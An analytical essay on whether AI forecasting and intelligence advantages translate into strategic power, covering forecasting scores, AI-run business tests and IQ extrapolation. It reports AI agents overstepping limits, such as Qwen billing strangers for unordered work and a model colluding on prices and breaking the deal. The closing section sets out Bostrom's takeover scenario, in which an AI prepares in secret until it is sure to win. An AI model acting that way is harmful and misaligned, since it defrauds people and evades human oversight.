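These estimates are not very reliable, and Alexander acknowledges most of the reasons in his footnotes. Several of the scores are guesses, partly worked out with the help of AI. A point near the bottom of the scale also represents more real progress than a point near the top. The score of 50 for Samotsvety comes from the team's own account of its record, which he describes as something of an advertisement, and a reviewer suggested 40 for messier conditions.

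That last doubt matters more than Alexander acknowledges. If Samotsvety is at 40, its lead over the professionals is 5 points instead of 15. The Samotsvety anchor then drops from 65 to 45, and the chess anchor becomes 40 + 3 × 5 = 55. With Samotsvety at 50, the same calculation puts the chess anchor at 95, but Alexander gives 85 and doesn't explain how he got it. One uncertain input can therefore move the chess estimate from slightly above the best human team to nearly perfect foresight.

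A deeper problem is that the anchors measure the size of some past improvements, not irreducible uncertainty. Two of them come from sports betting and chess. A strong enough chess player could always find the best move in a position, but a coup may depend on chance, such as whether a general's car starts. Alexander offers the anchors to get people arguing about numbers, and they are useful for that. His range of 4 to 12 percentage points is what AI would add if it improved on people about as much as earlier advances did.

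The progress of AI forecasters may answer the question better than any of this evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten, they have been gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale. At that rate they would go from 30 to about 52 in two years, above even the generous figure for Samotsvety. If they level off at 35 or 40 instead, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right. Wilson found no significant change in the bots' standing against professionals between spring and summer 2026, but two seasons are too few to show whether they have levelled off.

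### What a small edge is worth

Whether a few percentage points matter depends on how often a forecaster can use them. Goel and colleagues acknowledged that tiny differences can add up in betting or high-speed trading, and the total can be large.

A contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, which implies a 50 percent chance, but one bettor knows the chance is 54 percent. (This 54 is the true probability of each event, so it isn't comparable to Alexander's, which is an average confidence.) The bettor wants the fastest long-run growth in wealth. Because wins and losses multiply, that means maximizing the average change in the logarithm of wealth. For an even bet, the best share of wealth to stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which is 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08.

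With $1,000, the bettor stakes $80 and ends up with $1,080 or $920. The average gain in log wealth is:

0.54 × ln(1.08) + 0.46 × ln(0.92) = 0.0032

That is growth of about a third of a percent, too little to notice after one bet. But over 1,000 independent bets the bettor can expect about 540 wins and 460 losses, and 1.08⁵⁴⁰ × 0.92⁴⁶⁰ is about 25, so the $1,000 would become about $25,000. Luck still plays a large part, and the bettor has about a one in ten chance of having lost money after all 1,000 bets.

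The bettor also has to know how small the edge is. Someone who thinks the true chance is 58 percent when it is 54 will stake 16 percent of their wealth each time, and at that stake their long-run growth is zero.

For Alexander's forecaster, who typically differs from the market by 14 points, the same formula gives 0.04 per bet, about 12 times as much. Over 1,000 bets, that would turn one dollar into more money than exists. No market could pay that, so something in the calculation must fail well before 1,000 bets.

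Market size is usually the first limit on this growth. The calculation assumes that the bettor can always stake 8 percent of their money at the same price, but large bets push the price up. If fees or a worse price raise the cost of the contract from 50 cents to 52, the edge halves and the growth rate falls by three quarters, so 1,000 bets multiply the money by 2.2 instead of 25. The company founder who reported turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't do it again, because his AI system had already made most of the easy profits there.

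Other people also adapt. The same founder said that rivals with similar systems had begun to compete with him. Once enough traders know that the true chance is 54 percent, the price goes to 54 and the edge disappears. A wartime enemy who notices that the other side keeps guessing right will change plans or codes, with much the same effect.

Dependence between bets is harder to see and can be more dangerous. A thousand bets on oil prices, exchange rates and elections may all depend on whether one war breaks out. If they fall into 20 groups of 50 that win or lose together, the bettor effectively has 20 bets, and the typical growth is 7 percent. A bettor who treats the 50 bets in a group as independent and stakes 8 percent on each is trying to stake four times their wealth on a single event.

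Outside markets, a forecaster may never get to make 1,000 such bets. Goel and colleagues doubted that differences of a few percentage points would matter much in politics, policy or business, because the important events there are rare and a forecast is only one part of a decision that can go wrong in other ways. A government might face ten decisions in a decade as close as these bets. If it always picks the side with the 54 percent chance, it will be right 5.4 times on average, compared with 5 times if it tosses a coin.

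## Does an advantage in prediction carry over to long-term strategy?

Suppose a company correctly forecasts a 70 percent chance that a rival will cut its prices next spring. A forecasting tournament would score only that forecast, but to decide what to do, the company also has to work out what would happen if it cut its own prices first and what would happen if it didn't. It has to think of other options, such as buying the rival, and decide whether it cares more about profit this year or market share in five years.

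Other parts of a decision, such as thinking of options, can easily matter more than prediction. If cutting prices would earn a company $10 million and waiting would earn $11 million, choosing correctly between them gains $1 million. If buying a rival would earn $15 million, thinking of that option gains another $4 million. AI systems now match the best human forecasters, but they are still unreliable at running even simulated companies, though they are improving.

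### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast, written P(Y | X), gives the chance that event Y happens if event X happens. A causal forecast, written P(Y | do(X)), gives the chance that Y happens if someone *makes* X happen. Decision-makers usually need causal forecasts, and they can make serious mistakes by using conditional ones instead.

FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage, with and without a US law pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems. According to FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the model's estimates were 62 percent with a pause and 8 percent without one. It estimated a 1.5 percent chance that such a law would pass before the end of 2026. According to its written reasoning, Congress would act that fast only after some great shock, and that shock, rather than the pause itself,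 would make heavy damage more likely.

Some invented numbers show how a helpful law can look disastrous. Imagine 1,000 possible futures, 30 of which contain a shock:

| | Number of futures | Chance of disaster with a pause | Chance of disaster without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 30 | 66% | 70% |
| No shock | 970 | 6% | 7% |

Congress passes the pause in 14 of the futures with a shock and in 1 of those without. In the 15 futures with a pause, the chance of a disaster is (14 × 0.66 + 1 × 0.06)/15, or 62 percent. In the 985 without one, it is (16 × 0.70 + 969 × 0.07)/985, or 8 percent. These match Claude's figures, yet in this example the pause reduces the risk whether or not there is a shock. Imposing it in all 1,000 futures would lower the chance of a disaster to 7.8 percent, from 8.9 percent with no pause in any of them.

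The table gives the right answer because it separates futures with a shock from futures without one. Alexander points out that an AI system could do the same with many more variables. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but would take a machine little computation. The result will still be wrong if the list leaves out a variable that matters.

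FutureSearch sells a simpler method. The company tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome of each option separately. It recommends this only when one person will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision, as with a charity awarding a grant. It believes the method works as well as a very good human adviser, but bases this on reading the AI's reasoning, which is much weaker evidence than a scored track record.

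### How well do AI systems forecast the effects of a decision?

Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. They seemed to misunderstand the questions. The experts he spoke to think AI systems still trail top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expect gradual improvement. They are working on a better test, with results due in early 2027.

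Causal forecasts are even harder to score, because history happens only once. The institute's solution is Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*, in which players build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play out both versions.

Lee and colleagues ran two small pilots of this kind. They switched one civilization's government to a republic, or gave it 500 gold, and asked nine models to forecast the results. Every model forecast better on average when it knew about the change, though the gains in score were small (0.013 to 0.062). In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.17 on the ordinary questions and 0.36 on the republic questions, worse than always answering "50 percent". So the models could tell roughly which way a change would push the game, but at least one was poor at working out the consequences.

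Nobody knows how people would do on the same questions. Ten people tried 24 ordinary Freeciv questions, and their combined forecast was no better than giving every possible answer the same probability.

Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, whereas the effect of a real decision often depends on how other people react to it. AI forecasters seem to have trouble predicting those reactions. In *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, expert human forecasters reviewed the reasoning of leading AI systems. The systems' most common strategic failures were misjudging what political and business leaders had an incentive to do and whether those leaders would carry out their stated plans.

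### The horizon argument

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that even a very intelligent AI system would gain little from its intelligence in long-term strategy. Barak and Edelman's argument has four steps:

1. The further ahead people try to predict, the more uncertain the outcome becomes, until nobody can beat a simple rule of thumb.
2. Extra processing power therefore helps less with long plans than with short ones.
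3. Human occupations fit this pattern, since chief executives and politicians score lower on cognitive tests than doctors and economists.
4. An AI engineer would therefore outperform human engineers by much more than an AI chief executive would outperform human ones.

They define a long-term plan as one that takes years, involves many people, and can't be judged with confidence until someone has carried it out. Designing a bridge counts as short-term, because engineers can test how much weight the design will bear before anyone builds it.

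Barak and Edelman illustrate the argument with two firms. A human chief executive runs one with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. In the first, an AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this should raise market share. The AI chief executive of the second would instead follow a strategy too complicated to explain, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has found a winning answer to every possible reply. The board would have to trust the strategy blindly for years. Barak and Edelman think the world is too unpredictable for such strategies to work, and that sensible boards wouldn't accept them anyway. They can't rule out an AI system with superhuman intuition, but in 2022 they saw no evidence for one.

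They also doubt that AI systems can easily learn long-term strategy by trial and error. If every step of a plan has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, a 500-step plan succeeds only about 0.7 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰). A system rewarded only at the end would rarely get a reward to learn from.

### Does ability matter less over longer horizons?

Uncertainty grows with the forecasting horizon, as research on chaos and weather forecasting shows. Lee and colleagues found the same in the strategy game Freeciv. The average Brier score of nine models worsened from 0.205 when forecasting 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, and their errors on numerical questions grew almost fivefold.

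Some things stay predictable for much longer than others, though, and a good strategist can base a plan on them. In Freeciv, a civilization's technology count can't fall, but its treasury fell more than 40 percent below its peak in 91 percent of the games that Merrill and colleagues examined.

The evidence is mixed on whether ability helps less with distant forecasts. On yes-or-no questions about Freeciv, the correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy fell from 0.63 at 30 turns to 0.29 at 150 turns, as Barak and Edelman would expect, but rose to 0.56 at 210 turns. When Merrill and colleagues asked for a range of possible values instead, the correlation fell from 0.67 at 30 turns to −0.42 at 210 turns.

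The negative correlation between capability and accuracy fits the horizon argument rather badly, although it looks like strong support. If the distant future were unpredictable, more and less capable models would do equally badly, and the correlation would be about zero. It was negative because the more capable models extrapolated fast growth too far, as they did with epidemics. A forecaster who avoided this mistake would have an advantage even at long range.

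A small advantage can also be worth more in a long-term strategy, because more may be at stake. If a strategy's success would be worth $10 billion, raising its chance of success by one percentage point is worth $100 million on average. A better design for a $50 million bridge could not save that much.

### Planning again as events unfold

Strategists don't need to foresee the whole path if they can change the plan on the way. Imagine a drive with ten junctions. At each one, one of the two roads ahead is closed, but nobody knows which until the day of the drive. A driver who has to choose the whole route in advance has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through.

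Now suppose that drivers choose at each junction as they reach it. One picks the open road 80 percent of the time and another 95 percent. If a wrong turn ends the journey, the first driver gets through ten junctions 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰) and the second 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). The second driver is more than five times as likely to arrive, although neither can see past the next junction.

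Short-range skill gives a large long-range advantage mainly when mistakes are hard to undo. If two drivers can turn around after a mistake, for example, both will eventually reach their destination, and the better driver will just get there sooner.

The AI chief executive in the thought experiment can't benefit from replanning, because its strategy pays off only if the firm sticks to it. A real one would have no reason to follow a fixed strategy. Even a chess program recalculates after every move. But replanning requires feedback, and a firm that has merged with a rival may wait years to find out whether the merger was a mistake and have no way to reverse it.

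### Leaders, scientists and long plans

The Swedish test scores are weak support for the argument, since an occupation's average doesn't show what more ability would add. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman accept that companies might in theory do better with more intelligent chief executives, but find it implausible because the job pays so well that companies should already be hiring the best people. But they also write that evaluating human chief executives tends to be controversial. If boards can't tell who is good at the job, high pay won't ensure that they hire the right person.

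The essay's division of occupations is doubtful too. One reader objected that scientists also depend on long plans, citing the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove it, but it wasn't clear this would work until Grigori Perelman completed the proof about 20 years later. Meanwhile, many companies plan for the next quarter and many politicians for the next election.

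A narrower version of the distinction holds despite this objection. Mathematicians can check a finished proof before anyone relies on it, but a board can't check a ten-year strategy without waiting ten years. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to learn mathematics, and be trusted with it, sooner than management, but it doesn't show that management has less room for superhuman skill.

### AI systems that run simulated companies

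When Barak and Edelman wrote their essay, AI systems couldn't run anything for long. *Vending-Bench* (2025) was an early test in which AI models ran a simulated vending-machine business. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet run lasted only about 18 simulated days. The model tried to stock the machine with goods that hadn't arrived yet, then declared the business closed and emailed a protest about the fees the simulation kept charging.

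The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives each model $500 and a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The record has risen by about $822 a month. The best models work steadily all year and get good prices by negotiating hard with suppliers or finding better ones.

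Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. The estimate isn't based on any person's actual result. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of that. If the record kept rising at the same rate, models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, though AI progress is rarely linear for that long.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested models by having them run a software startup for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The models had to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers while tastes, competitors and the economy kept changing. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than $1 million, and none did so consistently. Every model did worse than a simple program that followed fixed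 rules.

This result fits the first step of the horizon argument, in which rules of thumb eventually do as well as sophisticated analysis. But the best models' behavior also shows the value of replanning. Claude Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy late into the run and kept its customers. Claude Opus 4.8 won more customers at first, did less once it had built up some cash, and lost all its customers midway through the simulation.

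*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight AI-run firms in the same market, also for 500 simulated days, each starting with $500,000 in cash. In some runs, a program with fixed rules replaced one of the models. The table shows each chief executive's average result over 24 runs, measured as cash plus leftover stock, minus the firm's starting value.

| Chief executive | Average result (thousands of dollars) | Share of runs ending in bankruptcy |
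|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +117 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +98 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +8 | 0% |
| Fixed rules | −47 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | 13% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | 38% |

The fixed rules beat five of the eight models, but they had an unfair advantage because the researchers had chosen them by testing policies in 75 simulated markets. GPT-5.6 Sol beat these rules but lost to a different set in *CEO-Bench*. A loss to a simple program therefore reflects the program and the market as much as the limits of intelligence.

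The results show that a firm can do very well without gaining power over its rivals, though they are averages from only three versions of the market. When GPT-6 Astra took over a firm from the fixed rules, that firm did $116,000 better on average and its seven rivals did $350,000 better in total. When GPT-5.6 Sol took over, the firm did $132,000 better and the rivals did $221,000 worse. Yan and colleagues suggest that Sol took more customers from its rivals, while Astra's rivals saved more by cutting their spending than they lost in sales.

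AI models that run businesses can also try to cooperate. In a version of the vending-machine test described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), three models ran competing machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

For now, these experiments support the conclusion about engineers and chief executives. Chen and colleagues note that AI agents are becoming proficient at short tasks such as software engineering, while most still struggle to keep a simulated startup in business. But better models keep earning more on the vending-machine test, which suggests that ability still helps over a simulated year. It is unclear how far these results apply to human managers, because the tests don't include any. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), which presents another such test, leaves a comparison with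 business students or working executives for future research.

### AI systems that run real businesses

Real businesses have been harder for AI models to run. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

Two later experiments by Andon Labs reportedly had different results. Business was booming two weeks after an AI agent took over a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But a reporter who visited Andon Labs' AI-run store in San Francisco that September found no customers and heavy losses (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

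In another test, seven leading models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the models sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work they hadn't ordered, and the researchers had to stop it. Most of the models were idle more than half the time.

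Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, had three newer models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each start five real businesses. All 15 lost money. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), each business had $1,000 and could not contact strangers to find customers. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales but spent so much on advertising that it lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini lost an average of $256 per business.

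These losses are poor evidence for the horizon argument because 77 hours is too short to test long-term strategy well. Few people could start a business and make a profit in that time. The models also did poorly at ordinary short-term skills. Claude turned 1.7 percent of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4 percent for a typical human-run business.

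## Can findings about human intelligence be extrapolated to AI?

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best people do, yet they lose money running a shop. Such a wide gap would be unusual in a person, because people who are very good at one kind of mental work tend to be at least decent at others. The gap is evidence against one assumption behind a common argument about AI, that a machine's abilities go together as a person's do. The argument is that because a few extra IQ points help a person a little, a machine with hundreds of extra points would win at nearly everything. It also depends on IQ points still meaning something far above the human range, and on each one helping as much as the last.

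### What an IQ of 250 would mean

An IQ score is based on a person's rank among other people. Test makers rank the results of a large sample and assign points so that the scores follow a bell curve. Someone who scores 130 did better than about 98 percent of people. The score doesn't measure how much better they think than someone who scored 115, whereas a stopwatch does measure how much faster one runner is than another. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because test makers define it that way.

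| IQ | SDs above the mean | How rare on a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 250 | 10 | 1 in 130 billion trillion |

With about eight billion people alive, the top-ranked person would score about 195. A higher score no longer describes a rank among living people.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that even if we knew a future AI system had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. An IQ of 130 is informative because researchers know how people with that score perform at school and at work, but nobody has such a record for machines. Bostrom adds that the system might not even have a normal adult's general intelligence, only a bundle of specialized algorithms for solving typical test questions.

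In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that scored relatively well on many IQ tests, according to *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013). In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) accept that IQ tests predict how people will do on many demanding tasks, but call them "clearly inappropriate" for a monkey or a new learning algorithm. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that a rise from 50 to 55 could be a significant improvement for an AI system, even if it looks small on the human scale.

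### Why a correlation doesn't measure returns

A validity of 0.22, the lowest estimate for job performance, describes how well ability predicts performance among the people in the studies. It isn't the benefit of an extra unit of ability, because it also depends on how much people differ:

correlation = gain per unit of ability × SD of ability / SD of performance

If everyone at a law firm had the same IQ, the correlation between IQ and performance would be zero, even though the job requires intelligence. If the firm also employed a few dozen chimpanzees, the correlation would be very high.

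The range-restriction formula shows how much the spread matters. Suppose a population varied ten times as much in ability as people do, while an extra unit of ability was worth the same and everything else varied as before. The correlation of 0.22 would become:

10 × 0.22 / √(10² × 0.22² + 1 − 0.22²) = 0.91

A wider spread of ability may also partly explain why capability predicts forecasting accuracy so much better across AI models than intelligence did among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. If the models' abilities were about four times as spread out as the volunteers', that alone would raise a correlation of 0.22 to 0.67, which is about the correlation for the models.

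Researchers disagree about how narrow the range of human intelligence is. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes a scale, defended by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, on which a "village idiot" and Einstein are almost side by side. The argument is that human brains are nearly identical, so people must differ only slightly from each other compared with how much they differ from other animals or possible machines. If so, AI would pass very quickly from below the least able person to above the most able one.

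The history of AI doesn't fit that prediction well. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) reviews data on Go and other fields, in which computers typically took decades to go from mediocre to top human performance. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* argues that similar brains don't imply a narrow range of ability. A car with a blocked fuel line, for example, won't run, even though it is almost identical to one that does. The 2017 essay discusses a biological version of this idea, in which harmful mutations keep many brains from working as well as the shared design allows.

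Decades of progress also reflect growth in computing power and funding, so they don't directly measure how wide the human range is. But even if it is wide, everyone in the job and forecasting studies was within it.

### An agent ten standard deviations above the mean

Working through the extrapolation shows how much depends on its assumptions. Suppose performance follows a bell curve, and rises in a straight line with ability however high ability goes. An agent *x* SDs above the mean in ability competes with a person picked at random. If *r* is the validity, then:

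chance that the agent does better = Φ(*rx* / √(2 − *r*²))

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of SDs above the mean. The agent's expected lead is *rx*. The gap between the two performances has a variance of 2 − *r*², of which 1 comes from the random person and 1 − *r*² comes from everything besides ability that affects the agent's performance.

| Agent's ability | Validity 0.22 | Validity 0.51 |
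|---|---|---|
| 1 SD above the mean (IQ 115) | 56% | 65% |
| 4 SDs (IQ 160) | 74% | 94% |
| 10 SDs (IQ 250) | 94% | 99.99% |

The opponent here is a random person, who is fairly easy to beat. Against the best of 100 random people, the agent with an IQ of 250 would win 99.6 percent of the time if the validity were 0.51, but only 39 percent if it were 0.22.

The weakest assumption is that the relationship between ability and performance is linear. Studies of precocious children suggest that ability keeps helping up to an IQ of roughly 160, which is 4 SDs above the mean, but there are hardly any people to study beyond that, so the relationship could take almost any shape there. The next table assumes a linear relationship up to 4 SDs and shows four possibilities for the agent at 10 SDs.

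| Value of each SD of ability above 4 | Validity 0.22 | Validity 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much as below 4 | 99.4% | Nearly 100% |
| The same | 94% | 99.99% |
| Half as much as the SD before it | 78% | 97% |
| Nothing | 74% | 94% |

All four curves fit the human data about equally well. Assuming the lowest validity and a straight line gives the same 94 percent as assuming the highest validity and no further benefit above an IQ of 160. Resolving the long dispute over validity would therefore not establish how much an IQ of 250 would help.

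The curve presumably differs from task to task. Even a very intelligent player can't beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe. Chess leaves much more room for skill, and the best programs never lose to people. But they draw with one another so often that organizers start their games from unbalanced positions. Lewis notes that luck matters too, since the stronger player wins more reliably at tennis than the stronger team does at football.

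AI benchmarks give a clear picture of returns that level off. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a statistical model that Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's expected score depends on its capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D*, and a number *a* for how sharply the benchmark separates models:

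score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

With *a* = 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. One more unit of capability raises that to 73 percent. Going from four units above the difficulty to five raises the score only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent, because the model already answers nearly every question correctly. The same one-unit gain might raise the score much more on a harder benchmark.

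Whether performance appears to rise in a straight line with ability also depends on the scale used for ability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 719 minutes. Lewis points out that if time horizon were a direct measure of ability, that single upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. AI progress looks much steadier on Epoch's index, where a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index came out. Neither scale is the true one, so the claim that performance rises in a straight line with ability is only meaningful for a specified scale.

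### Do AI models have a general factor?

AI models also have a general factor, and it is stronger than the human one. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) collected scores on 12 tests from a public website. They removed models that were close copies of others, leaving 591 of the original 3,862. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor explained 66 percent of the variance.

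Part of the difference comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so researchers can ask them hundreds of questions and measure each ability with little error. Even on the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63, higher than in people. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full intelligence test does, because they left out spatial ability, short-term memory and speed.

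Studies from 2026 have similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and warned that many benchmarks measure much the same thing. *AGC-Bench* tested 83 models on six kinds of creative work and found that one factor explained 81.5 percent of the variance. That factor remained after the researchers controlled for scores on a test of fluid reasoning. This is only modest evidence that creativity is separate from general capability, since a single reasoning test can't capture all of a model's general capability.

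AI models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks is 0.79 when both are of the same type, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 when they are of different types.

A general factor across AI models may not be the same as the human one, though. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Abilities may correlate across AI models for a similar reason, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer lists other reasons to expect strong correlations: developers design each model to improve on the last, train their models on much of the same text, and work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks. When he removed the effect of release date, the general factor's share fell from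 90 to 77 percent in a group of 19 models. Release date is therefore only part of the explanation, but this adjustment did not remove the other causes.

Krakauer also examined the scores left after removing the general factor. Models that did better than expected from that factor on competition mathematics also tended to do so on difficult science questions, and grade-school arithmetic and coding were related in the same way. The correlations between these two pairs were negative, but this may not mean that models trade one kind of skill for the other. Subtracting a factor that weights all five benchmarks about equally makes each model's leftover scores add up to roughly zero, so some of them had to be negatively correlated.

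Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations for the general factor, both of which would produce much the same benchmark scores. The factor may be "deep", meaning that a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises that ability improves the model at everything. Or it may be "contingent", in which case the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

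The analysis provided some evidence for the contingent view. The general component explained about half of the variance. Models that scored high on a second, weaker component were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, whose developer had concentrated on coding. This evidence is tentative at best, because the second component was only borderline significant.

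Whether the factor is deep or contingent matters a good deal for the extrapolation. If it is deep, a model far above people on today's tests should also be far above them at tasks nobody has tested. If it is contingent, the model will be good at whatever its developer worked on. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model learned in training.

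They also found that models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) scored higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. This shows that increasing a model's size brings diminishing gains in ability, but the extrapolation depends on how much greater ability improves results.

### Uneven abilities

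Even if AI models' abilities correlate with each other as strongly as these studies suggest, the tasks that are hard for them differ from those that are hard for people. Lewis thinks a task's difficulty for people correlates poorly with its difficulty for AI, and that this is why AI abilities look so uneven to us. He suggests human abilities would also look uneven to a bat, which would credit us with astonishing vision and "atrocious biosonar".

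An AI system can therefore be far better than people on average and still be worse at something essential. Suppose a business succeeds only if its manager gets three things right: planning, selling, and noticing mistakes. A manager with a 90 percent chance of getting each right succeeds 73 percent of the time (0.9³). A second manager who is much better at planning and selling, with a 99.9 percent chance at each, but has only a 50 percent chance of noticing mistakes succeeds about half the time.

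Developers can sometimes fix a weakness with little effort or hand that part of the job to a person, and the system's strengths then matter much more. For example, raising the second manager's chance of noticing mistakes to 90 percent raises the success rate from 50 to 90 percent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that odd errors don't by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that an excellent IQ test result doesn't show broad ability.

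### What human studies never vary

People in the job and forecasting studies differ in intelligence, but each has a single brain that runs at roughly human speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post, covers the chapter in which Bostrom distinguishes three ways a machine could surpass us: it could be much faster, consist of a great many minds working together, or think better in quality. Human test scores are mainly relevant to differences in quality.

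A company can easily make a model answer faster by running it on more hardware. Lewis observes that this speed has little to do with how intelligent we would call the model, though it can matter enormously. GPT-4 answering in a second is generally far more useful than GPT-5 answering in a year. But speed helps only with the thinking part of a job. If a project is 60 percent thinking and 40 percent waiting for tests, suppliers and permits, a team that thinks 100 times as fast still needs 41 percent of the original time.

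Copies are valuable when they can split up the work, for example by each reading a different document. They are less valuable as a crowd of advisers. Averaging forecasts removes independent errors, but copies of one model tend to make the same ones. If the errors of *n* forecasters correlate at *c*, averaging leaves this share of the original error variance:

*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*

Averaging the forecasts of ten people whose errors correlate at 0.2 reduces the error variance to 28 percent of a single person's, while averaging those of a thousand copies of an AI model whose errors correlate at 0.8 reduces it only to 80 percent of a single copy's.

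Untrained people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Memory athletes can train themselves to repeat hundreds, but Lewis notes that this doesn't make them general superintelligences. A language model can work with the full text of several books at once, so the difference between its memory and a person's is far larger than the difference between any two people's. Nobody can tell from human data how much that would help it negotiate or make a ten-year plan.

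Machines can also share what they have learned. A person who masters a job takes years to pass the skill on, and never passes on all of it. Once a developer has trained a model to do the job, every copy can do it, with the same flaws left by training. The usual explanation for able people's advantage at work is that they learn quickly. Learning speed may matter less for machines, because a slow learner that has to learn a job only once can still outperform a quick one that starts again each time.

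## Could much more intelligent AI systems dominate human institutions?

An AI system that learns a job once and runs as thousands of copies has an advantage over human workers. To dominate governments, companies and armies, it would also need power, meaning control over money, equipment and what people do. Arguments that AI will dominate are mostly about how it would turn ability into power.

### The argument in premises

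The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems will become far more capable than people at most mental work.
2. They can convert that ability into money, technology, influence over people, and force.
3. Human institutions can neither match this conversion nor stop it.

If all three are true, AI systems could prevail even if human institutions united against them. Whether they would try is a separate question that depends on their goals.

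Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known version of the argument that much more intelligent AI systems could dominate human institutions. Barak and Edelman list the "cognitive superpowers" he thinks an AI system might develop: hacking, technology research, economic productivity, social manipulation, strategizing, and improving AI itself. One superpower could lead to the others. For example, a system that is very good at hacking could steal money and spend it on research. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the system first improves itself, then prepares in secret while people could still stop it, and acts openly only when it is sure to win.

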